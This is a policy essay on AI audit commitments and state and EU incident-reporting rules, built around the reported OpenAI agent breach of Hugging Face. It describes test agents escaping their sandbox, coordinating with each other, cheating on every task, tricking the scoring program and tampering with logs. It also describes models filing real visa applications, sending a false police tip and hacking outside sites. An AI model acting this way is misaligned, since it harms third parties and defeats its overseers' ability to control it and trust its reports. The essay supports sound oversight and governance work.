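The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators but at first set no dates. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

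The order is odd because auditors need criteria, but the companies may hire them a month before the standards exist. The companies will also write those standards themselves. The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish any work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

State laws go further in some respects. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures that three states enacted in 2026:

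- Illinois requires developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access, the keeping of records and the publication of results.
- California will develop standards for auditors and create a state register of them. People and companies not on the register may not offer or conduct AI audits.
- Virginia told a state commission to work out how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

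Illinois has created a demand for audits, and California and Virginia are working on who may conduct them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's earlier frontier AI law, also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. That law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, so its value depends on whether someone can verify that evidence.

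### Independence, pay, secrecy and speed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. By October, six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

Chiodo thinks evaluators need contact with staff, which they get by working in the same office. But he also thinks this threatens their judgement, because they go to the Friday drinks, make friends with staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

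*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's published criticisms suggest that it audits honestly, but they don't reduce Anthropic's control over its access.

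Payment raises a similar problem. METR took no fee from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR (2026) used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which also chose the dates it covered. Working without fees is better than depending on fees from the companies being examined, but few organisations could do it, and the annual audits in Illinois will need many more auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that, for now, the audited company will often pay. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an urgent search for other ways to fund audits.

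Companies have real reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers on a project know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

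Publication is the harder question. Amodei promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Anthropic decides what counts as proprietary, and unfavourable findings will often include proprietary facts. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, given what METR published. It would be better if the company did not have the final decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version. A regulator with the full report could at least judge whether the redactions were fair.

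Speed may be the hardest problem to solve. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company, and a newer model sometimes comes out in less time than that. Chiodo wants an audit team to have the same roles as the development team, because nobody can properly audit a job they don't understand. If he is right, auditors will compete for staff with the richest companies in the industry. Automated monitoring could do some of this work, but Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that AI auditors aren't yet reliable enough to replace people.

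### When the evaluator causes the incident

Evaluators can also do damage. In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. The agents were part of another organisation's evaluation, which was meant to test alignment. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which the agents accessed no private data.

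The security company Irregular made a similar mistake when it gave the fictional target of a hacking test a name that turned out to match a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the domain was little known. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain.

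An auditor therefore needs some of the same controls as the company it audits. It should log what its agents do, confirm before each run which outside systems they can reach, and have someone watching who can stop them. Rules of engagement usually set out what a red team may do to its host, but Epoch AI wasn't the host. An evaluator whose agents can reach the open internet also needs a way to identify anyone the agents affect and notify them quickly, since those people never agreed to take part.

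## Which AI incidents must be reported, and which are

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires an AI company to tell anyone when one of its agents breaks into someone else's system. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force announced in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. But the announcement is not a statute, and the guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published that month is voluntary. The binding rules come from three states and the European Union.

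### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report every "critical safety incident".

The three texts define that term in almost identical words: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

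- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

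A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

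Three of the four kinds therefore require that somebody has already been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of even the most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft under the first kind until somebody was hurt.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
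| Deadline | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

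The EU's rule covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta list the outcomes that make an incident serious under the Act: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for a first report that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

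A report to one of the three states can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer can choose to add to the report later. In New York and Illinois, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be penalized up to $1 million the first time it fails to report and up to $3 million after that. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face that penalty.

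Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York may pass these summaries on to other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois refer to incident reports but not to these summaries, so important information may stay with a state agency that can do little about it.

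### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before then. According to the company's technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI's responders traced to a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

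On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service that supplied the agents with software. The responders took the service offline, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software that runs the service, about the vulnerability the agents had used. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

JFrog heard about the vulnerability within a day because security teams have a routine for reporting vulnerabilities. There was apparently no equivalent routine for reporting what the agents had been doing. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other, or even know that the agents had a shared message board.

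The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, describing it as the work of an autonomous AI agent. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to look at the evaluation again. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that it had found the address of one of OpenAI's systems during its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

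OpenAI therefore warned the main victim within about a day of its own alert, but this was a week after the intrusion had ended and four days after the victim had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

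### Six days on site

OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 29 July that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the agents' actions, and with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on the investigation at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

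They still learned that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

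According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' report but said it hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. He considered it an open question what the company had known, and when.

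OpenAI's own report answers part of that question by giving the dates of the alerts in May, June and early July. It is also fairly credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI. But it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June, and no outsider was free to ask.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

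Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already checked whether the attack met the definition. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack could qualify only as the fourth kind of event, deception by a model, and only if it met all three conditions for that kind.

The first requirement is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of log tampering, which came out two weeks after the hearing, makes this requirement easier to meet.

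The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether the models would deceive the company, so the exception for such tests arguably doesn't apply. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude the attack, but the exception in the law's text is narrower.

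The last part is the hardest to satisfy, because the deception had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that an attack with no injuries and little financial damage did so. One could argue that a group of agents breaking into another company unprompted should change estimates of catastrophic risk. But settling the matter would require details of the attack, which a reporting law is meant to obtain. Arnold and Llerena make the same criticism of the whole definition, since a developer may not be able to tell whether an event must be reported until after the investigation that the report is supposed to prompt.

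At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the attack. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In Europe, OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the Act required a report. Fischer and Presta explain that the attack caused none of the kinds of harm the Act lists, so the argument that OpenAI had to report it relies mainly on the Commission's non-binding guidance. The investigation shows a practical advantage of combining a vague rule with an active regulator, because the AI Office could ask for more information.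 California's officials decided that the state's law didn't apply and received no report under it.

### Lessons for two different readers

OpenAI's technical report draws separate lessons for security and alignment, and the security lessons apply to almost any organisation. Criminals will probably soon use groups of agents that share discoveries and try many routes at once, so organisations should not rely on any single safeguard. OpenAI recommends several independent layers of protection, tested continuously by an organisation's own AI red team. It also says that basic measures, such as giving each account as little access as possible, matter as much as ever.

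The alignment lessons are mainly for companies that train models. OpenAI classifies the agents' cheating as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of some impossible tasks in the test, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned goal. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

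A company like Hugging Face can use the first set of lessons but almost none of the second, while a rival developer needs both. A regulator who received only a date and a short statement would learn neither, which is a good reason for a reporting law to require a description of what the model did as well as what it broke into.

### Four events, four definitions

The table below applies two general definitions and two legal ones to four events. The leak is like EchoLeak or the hijacked agent at the furniture shop, and the chatbot's advice gives the wrong dose of painkiller for a child.

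Hoefer describes the visa case, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

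| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email make an assistant leak customers' data | Yes | No, because the attacker's instruction is the main cause | No | Possibly, if the leak infringes fundamental rights |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | No, according to California officials | Unclear, though OpenAI reported it |
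| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | Doubtful | Probably | No | Probably not |
| A chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose for a child | No | No | Almost certainly not, even if the child dies | Probably, if the child dies or is seriously harmed |

The visa applications are a doubtful example of a cybersecurity incident because the model used a public form in the ordinary way. One could say they violated the website's acceptable-use policy, and the US legal definition includes such violations, but a security team at the State Department would have had nothing to contain or repair. They fit the definition of a control incident much better, since the model was told to work on a practice form but acted on the live one.

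The bottom row is the most surprising. SB 53 seems to cover injuries only when they result from tampering with a model's weights, loss of control or a catastrophe. A chatbot that gives a bad answer is hard to describe as out of control, and one child's death is far below the threshold of 50 for a catastrophe. The EU's definition is based on what happened to people, so the cause matters less. But it is weaker on events like the visa applications, which are alarming mainly because of what they suggest a model might do next.

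The furniture shop would still have duties under personal-data law after the first event. But it isn't a frontier developer, so even a much broader SB 53 wouldn't require it to report anything.

The state laws also apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. Matias and Zhang argue that such a threshold can't account for agents, because the danger depends more on how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They would spread reporting duties across all the companies that supply and run a model.

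### When it happened, when they knew, when they told anyone

In another case that Anthropic disclosed, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report it.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. If the tip had been reportable in New York, the 72 hours would have started in late September at the earliest, and Anthropic might have met the deadline easily. None of the state deadlines starts when the incident happens, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never be late. Better monitoring would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a shorter deadline would have.

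The breach of an Australian government website shows the opposite problem. One of OpenAI's agents got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

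A deadline might well have prevented that wait, particularly New York's or Illinois's. Those start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't extend them by continuing to investigate. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so the developer has more room to argue that it hadn't discovered one until the investigation was over.

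But the reporting rules in all three states require developers to tell officials, not the organisation their agent broke into. Even a law like these that was broad enough to cover the Medicare breach could have left the Australian government waiting to hear about it. The October guidance includes telling affected parties among its ten practices, but doing so is voluntary.

Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A company may have good reasons to delay telling the public while a vulnerability remains open, but those reasons seldom justify a delay in telling the victims.

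### Counts without a denominator

Because the law requires so few reports, most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from voluntary databases. CSET (2025) found that the few independent ones rely mainly on news stories and other public reports. The AI Incident Database, for example, had collected more than 2,000 reports by 2024. These reports cover harm from AI systems already in use, so a harmless accident inside a company would usually not appear.

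Such a database shows what kinds of things go wrong, which can help a tester decide what to look for. It can't show how often they go wrong, because it contains neither the number of users nor the share of incidents that journalists missed. Suppose it lists 30 incidents for chatbot A and ten for chatbot B. If A has ten times as many users, B has had more than three times as many recorded incidents per user. If journalists also follow A more closely, they will have missed a larger share of B's incidents, and the true gap will be wider.

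Trends over time are just as hard to read. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a jump that summer, but companies had begun searching old records, and some of the events were months old. The first visa applications date from May. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website the same month, but Reuters uncovered this only later. The models may also have become more likely to do such things, but we can't tell from the number of disclosures.

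The databases may not count the same things, either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, so it would cover OpenAI's discovery on 5 July even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

Official figures won't fill the gap soon. California must publish anonymous, combined information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The individual reports are exempt from all three states' public-records laws. If the Hugging Face attack is below the reporting threshold, California's first report may have very little in it, and readers could easily take that to mean that little went wrong.

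### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, appeared in September 2026. It criticises both the US state laws and the EU's rules, noting that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
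2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify what data frontier developers must preserve;
6. encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

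The Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of what the first recommendation might achieve. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had seized control of an internal service. If the law had required companies to report near misses within 72 hours, a regulator would have heard by 8 July, three days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. Under California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and acted very quickly. A more realistic benefit is that OpenAI's leaders would have had to read the report before sending it.

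Reports of near misses could also overwhelm a regulator. OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models, and its own investigation reviewed millions of past model runs. A rule that covered every attempt to cheat would produce more reports than any state agency could read. To reduce the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a brief notice first and a full report once the emergency is over, and could report less urgent events together at regular intervals. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that show a failure of safety or security. They also want regulators to be able to adjust this list, because events that are surprising now may become routine within a year.

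The second recommendation would change the state laws less than it seems to. Their definition already applies to unreleased models, and their forms cover internal use. The obstacle to reporting accidents during testing is the harm threshold, which hardly any of them will meet.

Independent investigation would make more difference. OpenAI chose who investigated the Hugging Face attack, which dates they focused on and which subjects they did not examine. Arnold and Llerena propose giving the authorities their own investigative powers, since nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter in an unfamiliar kind of incident. An investigator with such powers could have asked who received the June alert and why the evaluation continued.

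The fourth and fifth recommendations would help such an investigator. Hugging Face knew an AI agent was attacking it, but the two companies confirmed the connection only when OpenAI found the stolen credentials and wrote to Hugging Face. If OpenAI's later alert hadn't gone off, confirmation might have taken much longer. Rules on preserving data also matter more when the agents under investigation have tried to alter the logs.

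### Candid reports as evidence

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts. A more thorough report may therefore expose the company to more legal risk.

Existing laws do little to keep incident reports from being used against the developers that file them. Exemptions from public-records laws keep journalists and competitors from obtaining a report, but they don't prevent someone who sues the company from demanding the company's documents. In Illinois, the developer must send its report to the attorney general, who is also the only official who can sue it for breaking the law. A lawyer advising a developer there would probably recommend writing only the short and plain statement the law requires.

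Companies already investigate incidents with lawsuits in mind. OpenAI says its outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike and other experts to help them. This common arrangement can help a company keep some of what its investigators write out of court. OpenAI still published a long report, so the arrangement needn't prevent disclosure, but the company decided what to include.

The legal risk of reporting is hard to measure. Fischer and Presta think companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack someone, because the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Companies could still face civil suits, and a report showing that staff had ignored several warnings would be valuable evidence of negligence. The penalty for not reporting is small by comparison. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue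 of any developer large enough to be subject to it.

In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommended that regulators protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's proposed safe harbours have a similar purpose. They would be promises from the government to the companies, unlike the safe harbours for outside researchers.

A broad safe harbour could let a careless company escape responsibility simply by reporting an incident. A narrower one could avoid most of this risk. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also withdraw the protection from companies that report late, leave out important facts or fail to fix the problem. Victims would keep their claims, though they might have to work harder to prove them. GovAI's suggestion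 of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much more companies would disclose with this protection.

Without some change, developers that disclose incidents are likely to be worse off than those that stay silent. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI published more about the Hugging Face attack than any law clearly required, and its critics have used that report to show which warnings it missed. They would have had much less evidence against a developer that ignored the same warnings and published nothing.
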